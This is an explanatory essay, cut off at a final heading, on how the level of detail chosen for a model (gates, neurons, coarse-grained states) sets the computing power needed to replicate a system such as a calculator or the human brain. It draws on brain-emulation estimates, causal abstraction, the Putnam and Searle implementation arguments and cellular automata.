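# Levels of abstraction and estimates of the computing power needed to replicate a system

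## Describing a machine at different levels and counting its operations

Any physical system that processes information, such as a microchip or a brain, has more than one correct description. A computer can run a model based on any of them, but some models need far more computing power than others. An estimate of the computing power needed to replicate a system therefore depends on how much detail the replica must contain. Engineers know which details matter in a chip because they designed it. Nobody knows which details matter in the human brain, and the published estimates that Carlsmith (2020) collected for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, in units that do not always match. Forecasters of artificial intelligence want this figure because the brain is the only known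 system with the full range of human abilities, so its computing power suggests how much hardware a machine of equal ability would need. Early forecasters compared the figure directly with the expected power of computers in coming decades, and later ones have used it to estimate the computation needed to train an AI system.

When someone keys 3 + 4 into a pocket calculator, what happens next can be described accurately at several levels. A physicist could describe electric charges moving through silicon. An electrical engineer would describe transistors, tiny switches that pass or block a current depending on the voltage at a control terminal. A logic designer would ignore the exact voltages and describe gates, small groups of transistors that turn ones and zeros at their inputs into a one or a zero at their output. The chip's programmer would describe a list of machine instructions (fetch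 a digit, add, carry, store), and the owner would describe a device that adds two numbers.

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a 1982 text on how to study vision, Marr described a supermarket cash register at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. It adds, because the rules of addition match what shoppers expect of a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, and buying nothing costs nothing). The middle level is how it adds, for instance by writing numbers as decimal digits, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register, with quite different hardware. Different procedures can also perform the same computation. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly do their arithmetic directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert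 to binary and back.

A *level of abstraction* is the choice of which parts, states and time steps of a system a model represents and which it ignores. A *model* here is a set of rules that a computer can run to predict what the system does. The model's *state* is the list of values it holds at one moment, such as a one or a zero for every wire in a model made of gates. Its *time step* is the amount of simulated time that passes each time the rules turn the old state into a new one.

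For computers, the AI pioneer Newell (1980) gave a fuller account of what makes a level in *The Knowledge Level*. Each level has a medium, components that process the medium, rules for combining the components, and laws that determine the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts. From the lowest level up, the medium changes from electrons to voltages and currents, then to bits, then to symbols. Newell observed that a complete specification at one level, together with the starting conditions, determines a definite behaviour. A modeller can therefore run that level without also running the ones beneath it, so it makes sense to estimate the computing power needed for each level separately. He also observed that a system may not have a description at a given level. An arbitrary electronic circuit, for example, has no description in terms of logic gates, because nothing in it has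 to behave like a one or a zero. By the same reasoning, whether a brain has a usable description above its chemistry is an empirical question.

### The price of a level

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The computer running the model performs the operations, not the system under study. Carlsmith assumes only that a machine doing enough floating-point arithmetic could perform the tasks that neurons perform, not that neurons do anything resembling it themselves.

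For a model that keeps pace with the real system, the cost is a product of three factors:

**cost per second = number of parts × updates per part per second × operations per update**

A model that runs a hundred times slower than the original needs a hundredth of the FLOP/s. The table below applies the formula to the calculator, using invented numbers to show how each factor affects the result.

| Description of the calculator | Parts | Updates per part per second | Operations per update | Operations per second |
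|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine instructions | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Logic gates | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Transistors | 400 | 100,000 | 20 | 800,000,000 |
| Moving charges | 10^9 | 10^14 | 50 | 5 × 10^24 |

Moving from gates to transistors raises all three factors. There are 4 times as many parts, because each gate in this example contains four transistors. Updates are 100 times as frequent, because a transistor model has to follow the voltage through its intermediate values, while a gate model needs only the settled result of each switching event. Each update takes 20 times as much work, because it involves evaluating an equation that relates current to voltage rather than checking a gate's inputs once. The total number of operations therefore grows by a factor of 4 × 100 × 20, or 8,000. Moving from transistors down to moving charges raises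 all three factors again, by much larger amounts.

The three factors can change in different directions. Between instructions and gates, the last factor falls from ten operations to one, because a gate does less than an instruction. The total still rises a hundredfold because there are many more gates and they change more often. From the top row to the bottom, the computing power needed to replicate this toy machine spans more than 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

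FLOP/s leaves out other hardware requirements, chiefly memory and the movement of data between memory and processors. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough of both to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warns that his figures therefore cannot show which actual machines would be adequate. This assumption is generous. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to model whole nervous systems, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit emulation of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. Every two years, peak FLOP/s has roughly tripled, while the speed of memory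 has grown by a factor of 1.6 and that of the links between chips by 1.4.

### Three aims of replication

The purpose of the replica determines which rows of such a table a modeller can use. The least demanding aim is to reproduce the *same outputs*, so that the same keys produce the same display. A second aim adds the *same inner dynamics*, so that the replica also passes through states corresponding to the original's as it produces the display. A third is to reproduce the *same particular individual*. For the calculator, that would mean one specific calculator, with the subtotal its owner left in memory yesterday and a 7 key that sometimes registers twice.

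Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a scanned brain into software, used the words *simulation* and *emulation* to separate the first aim from the second. In their formal version, a system has a state x, a rule f that updates the state in the light of inputs I, and a rule g that produces the output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f after a relabelling that pairs every state of one system with exactly one state of the other. An emulation therefore produces its outputs in the same way as the original, which a simulation need not do.

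The difference between simulation and emulation shows up in unusual cases. A laptop program that adds in binary and prints the result is a simulation of a decimal calculator, and its answers to everyday sums look the same. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, so standard binary arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10^−17 for 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, where a decimal calculator shows zero. Zanichelli and colleagues give a human example, a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

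Zanichelli and colleagues also include the level in their definition, under which an emulation reproduces the inner causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The same program can then be an emulation at one level and only a simulation at the next. A gate-by-gate copy of the calculator emulates its gates but not its transistors, because it contains no voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that ordinary emulators of old computers similarly reproduce the contents of memory and what the processor does to them. They leave out the electronics, because simulating them would slow everything down and add little that users care about. There are exceptions, such as analogue video effects, which may require a detailed model of the circuit.

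The strict definition is too demanding for models of brains. Even three connected neurons can form a chaotic system, in which two runs that start almost identically diverge until they no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the brain could just as well have done, though it would not reproduce what the brain actually did.

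The choice of aim limits the choice of level. Someone who wants only the right outputs may use any level that produces them, and has every reason to pick the one that needs the least computation. Carlsmith, for example, asks how much computing power is enough to perform tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving a software problem, and he leaves out consciousness and personal identity. Studying the brain does not give him the minimum computing power needed for these tasks. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available for study is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would be enough.

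Someone who wants to reproduce a system's inner dynamics has to specify which dynamics, and the model must be at least detailed enough to include them. If the aim is to reproduce the switching of the gates, the first two rows of the table are ruled out, however accurate their sums. The third aim also requires the model's state to include whatever distinguishes this individual from others of its kind. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for brain emulation become more demanding in roughly the same way. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. If those memories depend on the strengths of single connections, a model that averages over thousands of neurons might conceivably meet the first criterion, but it cannot represent the detail that the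 second requires. Sandberg and Bostrom also list, but do not examine, the criterion that an individual emulation *be* the original person.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Readers need only a little neuroscience to follow estimates for the brain. A *neuron* is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives signals mostly through branching extensions, the dendrites, and keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, a *spike*, travels down a long fibre, the axon. The axon's branches end at *synapses*, the junctions through which one neuron's spike affects another neuron. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers often simplify the size of this effect to a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights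 change with the history of activity in both neurons, and researchers think that the longer-lasting changes underlie learning and memory.

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give a more exact figure of 86 billion, with some 69 billion in the cerebellum, which has only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are harder to count, and estimates for the whole brain range from 10^14 to 10^15. The most precise estimate is 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 per cent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. A modeller who treats synapses rather than neurons as the parts therefore multiplies the first factor in the formula for computing power by somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand.

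The brain contains about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, direct electrical contacts between cells, and chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Carlsmith lists all of these as possible contributors to what the brain computes. Adding them to a model that has only neurons, spikes and weights increases the number of operations the model requires.

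The second factor, updates per part per second, depends on how the modeller treats quiet periods. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus often show average resting rates of only 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. Yet most simulations update every neuron and synapse at a fixed time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, so each part is updated 10,000 times per second even when nothing has happened to it. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this can reduce the computing needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude without changing the level of description. However, the saving is smaller in dense networks that spike often, and the method is hard to apply to neuron models whose voltages change continuously.

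## When a coarser description is a correct model of a finer one

Comparing the computing power needed at two levels is meaningful only if the model at each level is correct. An exact test for a coarse model is to predict the next coarse state in two ways. One can run the detailed model for one step and then discard the unwanted detail, or discard the detail first and then run the coarse model for one step. The coarse model is correct if both methods give the same coarse state, whatever detailed state the system starts in.

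To write this down, let x be a state of the detailed model and f the rule that updates it. The coarse model has its own update rule, g (not the output rule g in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation). A grouping map π assigns every detailed state to one coarse state, and this assignment is the *coarse-graining*. The condition is

**π(f(x)) = g(π(x)) for every detailed state x**

If the system receives inputs, both rules also take the input, and the equation must hold for every input. Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation pairs the states of two systems one to one, whereas π may put any number of detailed states into the same group. This grouping produces the saving, because the coarse model doesn't have to distinguish between states in the same group. If the equation holds for one step, it also holds for any number of steps, because each coarse step starts from the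 group that the detailed model has reached.

### One bit stored three times

Suppose a machine stores one bit as three copies to protect it against faults. At each step it reads the copies, takes the majority value, flips it and writes the result back to all three. Its detailed state is one of eight triples, such as (1,0,0). Two candidates for π are the majority value and the first copy alone. In both cases the natural coarse rule g is "flip the bit". The table shows the result of checking both candidates in every state.

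| x | f(x) | Majority of f(x) | Majority of x, flipped | First copy of f(x) | First copy of x, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| (0,1,1) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| (1,0,1) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
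| (1,1,1) | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If π returns the majority value of the three copies, the two routes agree in all eight rows. If π returns the first copy instead, they disagree at (1,0,0), where the machine flips the majority value, 0, and writes three 1s, while the coarse model flips the faulty 1 to 0. They disagree at (0,1,1) for the same reason.

No other choice of g would make the first-copy model correct. The states (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) both count as "1", but the machine takes one to (1,1,1) and the other to (0,0,0), so a rule whose only input is the "1" cannot predict both. In general, a grouping has a correct coarse rule exactly when detailed states in the same group always move to the same group.

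If nothing outside the machine disturbs it, it never enters either of the two bad states, because all its copies agree after one step. An engineer who only watched it run this way would see no error in the first-copy model. The error appears when something outside the machine flips a single copy. A modeller who is sure that this never happens can check the condition on only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), where the first-copy model satisfies it.

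The majority model and the detailed model are both correct, but the majority model needs less computation. A majority vote over copies a, b and c takes four logic operations, for example (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)). The detailed model also needs one operation for the flip and three to write the copies, so it uses eight per step. The majority model uses two per step, a flip and a write, plus four at the start to find the majority. Over a million steps, the detailed model uses 8,000,000 operations and the majority model uses 2,000,004, and their predictions of the majority bit are identical.

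Coarser models need even less computation. If the time step is twice as long, the bit flips twice and returns to its old value, so the correct rule is to do nothing. If π puts all eight states into a single group, the condition holds again, but the model requires no computation and predicts nothing. The condition can show that a model is correct, but which correct model to use depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Outside digital machines, the two routes rarely agree exactly, so modellers settle for a coarse model whose errors stay small.

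### Matching interventions as well as runs

Understanding how a system works, and not only what it does when left alone, requires asking what would happen if a part were changed from outside. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of coarse models that must also predict the results of such changes, called *interventions*. A causal model consists of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules and sets the variables directly.

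Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an election in which 99 voters decide on a proposition and the campaign may air either or both of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and keeps only each group's total and the winner. For the coarse model to be correct, airing an advertisement in it must give the same probabilities as airing it in the detailed model and then adding up the votes. The coarse model has no counterpart to forcing a single voter to vote yes, so anyone interested in the effect of bribing individual voters needs the detailed model.

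The three-copy machine has the same limitation. Setting all three copies to 1 corresponds to setting the coarse bit to 1, but setting only the first copy does not correspond to any setting of the coarse bit, because its effect on the majority depends on the other two.

Beckers and Halpern tightened an earlier definition, which let the modeller freely choose which detailed intervention corresponds to which coarse one. They show that this freedom allows absurd results. For example, suppose a variable Y always copies X in one model, while X and Y vary independently in another. If the modeller pairs "set X" in the first with "set X and Y to the same value" in the second, each model counts as an abstraction of the other. If the modeller considers no interventions and only one starting condition, two unrelated models can satisfy the earlier definition. In Beckers and Halpern's definition, the grouping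 of states determines which interventions correspond. The version they expect to be most useful in practice, *constructive abstraction*, also sorts the detailed variables into separate groups. Each group determines the value of one coarse variable, and the coarse model may omit any variables left over.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define *implementation*. A physical system implements an abstract computation when the system's states and changes match those of the computation. The paper's example is a circuit of three logic gates that compares two pairs of items. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, another does the same for the last two, and the third outputs 1 if the other two gates' outputs are equal. A child may be following this procedure when they see two matching shapes and two matching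 faces and answer that both pairs show the same relation.

The circuit is a constructive abstraction of a small neural network with thirteen units. One unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. These two units hold equal values only when the inputs are equal, so together they correspond to the first gate. Another pair corresponds to the second gate and the output unit to the third, while four units correspond to nothing in the circuit. Forcing the second pair to hold unequal values changes the output exactly as forcing the second gate to 0 would. To get one answer, a program that multiplies by every weight in the network, including zeros, needs 36 multiplications and 27 additions, while the circuit needs three gate evaluations.

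Trained networks tend to spread information over many overlapping units. Researchers who looked for the same circuit in a trained network found no set of units that matched a gate. They found the circuit only after a rotation, which replaces the unit values in a layer with weighted sums of those values. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a modeller to re-describe the system's variables before grouping them. They hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some such re-description.

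### Marr's levels and levels of size

Marr's three levels, which separate a device's task from its procedure and its hardware, are easy to confuse with the levels that π connects. Each of Marr's levels concerns a different question about the system, whereas coarse-graining only reduces the detail in the answer to a given question. A description at any of Marr's levels can therefore be coarse or fine.

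| Marr's level | Coarse description | Fine description |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Names the objects in pictures with a given average accuracy | Makes the same mistakes as a person on each single picture |
| Procedure | Stochastic gradient descent, a way of training a network by many small corrections | A Python program for Adam, one variety of that method, with every setting fixed |
| Hardware | A map of the connections between brain areas | The ion channels in each neuron's membrane |

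A description can thus be detailed in one sense and abstract in the other. The Python program specifies each correction exactly but not the kind of machine that will run it. The map of brain areas describes only hardware, but so coarsely that nobody could run it as a model of vision. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, warn that Marr's terms can mislead here, because hardware can also be described at many levels of abstraction. They doubt that the brain has the kind of middle level Marr described, in which a short and intuitive procedure links its hardware to its behaviour.

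The task alone does not determine how much computing power is needed. The philosopher Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares two machines that output zero for every number they receive. One outputs zero immediately. The other first searches exhaustively to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. The second machine can need any amount of extra computation, depending on the number. Anyone asking how much computing power it takes to do "what the system does" has to specify a procedure and how finely to describe it.

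### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The groupings so far have been sensible ones, such as majorities, vote totals and pairs of units, but the equation does not require π to be sensible. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary object implements every *finite-state automaton* without inputs, meaning a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers reconstructs the argument as follows.

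1. An object implements a computation if some grouping of its physical states makes their succession match the succession of states in the computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives a version of this view under the name "simple mapping account".
2. No ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity always reach it from outside.
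3. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore passes through seven one-minute stretches that have no physical state in common.
4. A grouping may put any physical states together, however little they resemble each other.
5. To make the rock implement a machine that alternates between A and B, let A be the first, third, fifth and seventh stretches and B the other three. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine would.

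The same method works for any other object and automaton of this kind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued for a similar conclusion in less detail, using the example of a wall that implements the word processor WordStar. If these arguments are right, the statement that a brain performs some computation is true but uninformative, since it is equally true of a rock.

Chalmers accepts the second premise. He also does not object to a grouping just because it is strange, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural ones. He rejects the first premise. On his account, an object implements an automaton only if it *would* make the right transition from every state of the automaton, including those that never come up, however it came to be in that state. Putnam's grouping matches only one actual run, so he checked the equation along a single path rather than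 for every x. A slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 might have put the rock into a physical state that belongs to no group.

However, Chalmers found that this requirement is too weak by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it is in. With the dial at position 1, the clock's readings can stand for one run of the automaton. With the dial at position 2, they can stand for a run from a state that the first run missed, and so on until every state has a counterpart. All the transitions are reliable, so by this requirement any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

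The trick is harder with inputs, because the same state must lead to different next states depending on the input. A system can solve this problem by keeping a log of all its inputs. Any system with a log and a dial implements every automaton that has the same outputs. For example, with both of these, the machine that always prints zero would implement the exhaustive search for primes.

To rule out false implementations, Chalmers requires each state of the computation to be a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify, for every combination of their values. A false implementation could satisfy this only if each region contained a record of all the others. With three components, such a system would triple in size at every step and be about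 5 × 10^47 times its original size after a hundred steps.

Chalmers thinks that these impossibly large systems should not count as implementations, but concedes that his definition includes them. He also concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move the contents of a memory location around as space becomes free. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. That may matter for theories of consciousness, but a trace cannot serve as a replica, because it contains the response to only one history of inputs. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that accounts which exclude universal implementation still allow one system to implement several automata at once. *Computational Implementation*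 (2016) treats physical realization as a basic concept, like cause or knowledge, that no list of conditions will define.

A recent result revives the objection in a stronger form that applies to causal abstraction even with interventions included. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if a neural network's layers may be re-described in arbitrarily complicated ways, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Their proof restricts interventions to values that some input could produce. It also makes a few assumptions about the network, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

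Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem. In one task, a model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. Language models with random weights cannot do this, but the researchers trained a flexible mapping between each such model and a simple algorithm that can. When they swapped internal values between runs on different sentences, the models' outputs changed as the algorithm predicted in 100 per cent of tests. When they restricted the mapping to rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

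Geiger and colleagues do not regard this as fatal. The proof shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and such control is much of what people want from a causal explanation. They add that a good explanation should also predict behaviour on untested inputs. A child who really follows the three-gate procedure with shapes and faces should also succeed with shapes and arrows. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this, so they conclude that prediction requires tighter limits on the mapping, and that the right limits may differ between brains and artificial networks.

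### The cost of the mapping

Estimates of computing power require limits on π, because without them "the computation a system performs" has no definite size. The seven minutes in Putnam's rock example could count as seven steps of a two-state machine or, if divided into shorter stretches, as seven billion steps of any program at all, and nothing about the rock makes one count more correct than the other.

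To build Putnam's grouping, a person has to know which state the automaton should be in at each minute, and finding that out generally means running the automaton. The rock contributes only a series of distinct states. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* also rejects such examples on grounds of computational complexity. A fair estimate of the computation required would include translating the input into the system's states, running the system, and translating its states back into an answer. Translation takes four logic operations for the three-copy machine but is the entire computation for the rock.

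The size of the mapping also matters when interpreting the neural network result. In one set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues studied a three-layer network and used a ten-layer network as the mapping. A perfect match is weak evidence about a network when the mapping is larger than the network itself.

Even a strict limit on the mapping π leaves more than one answer. Chalmers expects the brain to implement many automata, depending on which part of it someone describes and in how much detail. An estimate of the brain's computing power therefore needs both a stated level of description and a mapping that does little of the computation itself.

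### Matching model parts to brain parts

Neuroscientists face this choice whenever they compare a model with a brain. Cao and Yamins start from a criterion that the philosophers of science David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. Under this criterion, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisation in the brain, and the mathematical dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. This rules out curve-fitting, but it leaves open how closely the parts must match and how much detail the model must have. Cao and Yamins add a requirement on each point.

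Cao and Yamins require a model to be detailed enough to run. It has to take the same kind of input as the brain, including new inputs, and produce the behaviour in question. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails because it cannot turn the pixels of a picture into the name of an object. A model of that ability needs many separate units within each area. Among the models that run, they favour the least detailed one that still captures whatever matters for the ability and predicts the behaviour.

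Cao and Yamins propose that the mapping π between a model and a brain may be as flexible as the mapping needed between two animals' brains, but no more flexible. Even comparing two monkey brains requires a mapping, because no two monkeys have the same neurons. In the higher visual areas, researchers usually predict the activity of a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the activities of neurons in the same area of another. Experimenters can therefore measure the limit on π. Cao and Yamins expect something close to a one-to-one match in the retina and a looser one deeper in the visual system. No experiment has yet recorded enough neurons to settle whether weighted sums are the right class of mapping.

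The two requirements exclude models that only match a system's outputs. A network with one very large layer can approximate the outputs of a network with many layers, but matching its units to a series of brain areas would need a different kind of mapping from the one that relates one monkey's brain to another's. Similarly, a seven-layer network can reproduce the outputs of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, although its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell.

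Some models come close to meeting both requirements. Several groups have trained layered networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories and then compared the layers with recordings from the visual system. Early layers best predict activity in the first visual area of the cortex, middle layers in an intermediate area, and late layers in an area near the end of the visual pathway. In that last area, the networks account for about half of the variance in neurons' responses to pictures. Cao and Yamins, using unpublished data, put the figure at about 87 per cent after adjusting for how well one animal's responses predict another's.

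The networks contain only average spike rates, with no ion channels and no timing of single spikes. Cao and Yamins conclude that finer detail has so far been largely unnecessary for explaining how primates recognise objects at a glance. An estimate of the computing power needed for that ability can therefore count units, each standing for a neuron or a group of neurons, and updates to their rates. The conclusion may not hold for other abilities. Cao and Yamins call the spike-rate description provisional and apply it mainly to behaviour on time scales of a few hundred milliseconds to seconds. They also note that nobody would expect a drug to act on such a network as it acts on a brain, so a model for predicting the drug's effects would need some of the chemistry that these networks leave out.

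## What allows fine detail to be left out

How much detail a model can omit depends on how strongly a system's small-scale events affect its large-scale ones. A model of rapid object recognition, for example, seems not to need ion channels, but models of other abilities may. Sandberg and Bostrom call the favourable case *scale separation*. When two aspects of a system exist on very different scales of size, energy or time, the larger, slower one can become independent of the smaller, faster one. A modeller can then predict the larger one without tracking the smaller one.

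The atoms in a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field in complicated ways, but a model that contains only the large-scale patterns of light accurately predicts how those patterns grow and decay. This is possible because a laser has scale separation. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation because swirls of all sizes affect one another. Weather forecasters can still predict the large swirls without simulating the smallest, but they have to add approximate corrections for the small ones and lose accuracy as a result. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the smallest is therefore slightly too strong.

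The case for feasible brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that rules at some level account for any difference the events below it make. A simulation of every particle in a brain would presumably do whatever the brain does, but no practical computer could run it, so an emulation has to stop at a higher level. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several possible cut-offs. A simple rule for a synapse's effects might replace the chemistry inside it, or the concentration of a chemical might replace its individual molecules. They think it less likely that small columns of cortical neurons could replace single neurons. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

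### How engineers separate the levels of a computer

Computers have scale separation because engineers build it into every gate. Suppose a chip represents 0 by a voltage near 0 volts and 1 by a voltage near 1 volt. Each gate treats any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as a 1, and its output is always within 0.1 volts of the ideal value. A 0 that leaves one gate at 0.1 volts can pick up almost 0.2 volts of interference on the way to the next gate and still count as a 0. The next gate's output is again within 0.1 volts of the ideal value, so the interference isn't passed on.

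Errors accumulate in a chain of amplifiers that simply copy their input. If each one adds an error of 0.05 volts, a 0 reaches 0.5 volts after ten stages, and nobody can tell whether it began as a 0 or a 1. In a chain of gates, the error is still at most 0.1 volts after ten stages or ten million. A model made of gates satisfies the mapping condition because the thresholds ensure that all voltages that count as 0 have the same effect on the next gate's bit.

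A large enough disturbance can still push a voltage across the gap. Redundancy suppresses many of the errors that remain. Take the three-copy machine again, and suppose that each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is

**3p² − 2p³**

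If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a majority vote reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 3,400. Over a hundred steps, a single copy has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error. The machine votes and rewrites all three copies at every step, so the chance that the majority is ever wrong in that time is only about 3 per cent. Voting helps only when each copy is right more than half the time and the copies fail independently, so it does not protect against a power surge that flips all three.

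Ignoring fine detail makes a signal more reliable but limits how much information it can carry. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, illustrates this with an arm used for signalling. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If every angle that an observer can distinguish counts, it conveys much more, but the observer will misread it more often. For the same reason, analogue computers, which calculate with the continuous physical properties of their components, can in principle use far less energy and far fewer parts than digital ones. Digital computers use the extra energy and parts to keep noise out.

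### Coarse models of systems that nobody designed

Some systems have levels of abstraction that nobody designed. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such levels in elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

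Some of the rules produce patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram, who studied and numbered the rules, proposed that most of the complex ones are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find their state after a million steps much faster than running every step. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to predict. If he is right and the brain is such a system, it might seem that no model that needs less computing power could replace a detailed one.

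Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and assigned a coarse value to each possible block. They then checked whether the mapping condition held when N steps of the detailed rule counted as one step of the coarse rule. If the condition failed for any starting pattern, they tried another assignment of coarse values or another block size.

Rule 146 is a cellular automaton whose fine detail can be left out. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting pattern looks random, but three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Stretches of three or more 1s therefore never form or grow, and they shrink by one cell at each end per step. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow the simple rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours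 are also 1. One update of a block replaces three updates of each of its three cells, so simulating the blocks takes one-ninth as many updates.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right exchanged, 0 and 1 exchanged, or both. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster method to extend part of the search to blocks of seven cells. They also found no coarse version of those 16, and left open whether any exists. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to assign the coarse values 0 and 1 to blocks of seven cells, far too many to try one by one, so finding a correct coarse model can be hard even when the detailed rule is short.

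These results weaken the conclusion that Wolfram drew from irreducibility. Irreducibility limits predictions of every cell, but questions about larger structures in the same system may have quick answers. However, the count of 240 includes some coarse models of little use. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, and it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. The pattern 01010 can appear only in its starting row, because the rule never produces it. A model that assigns 1 to this pattern and 0 to all other blocks of five is correct, but it predicts only zeros after the first step. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives a somewhat better example, an automaton with 14 cell states that can imitate every other automaton. Its four-state coarse version tracks three kinds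 of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. So an irreducible system may have a coarse model that takes little computing power, but that model won't necessarily predict what the modeller cares about.

The longer paper also distinguishes two kinds of detail that a coarse model can discard. Some differences between detailed states disappear within a few steps, while others keep spreading but never affect the coarse description. In rule 146, altering one short segment can change more and more cells without limit, while the solid stretches shrink exactly as before. A coarse model can therefore predict the coarse behavior perfectly even when the detailed system is extremely sensitive to small changes.

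### A test for a self-contained level

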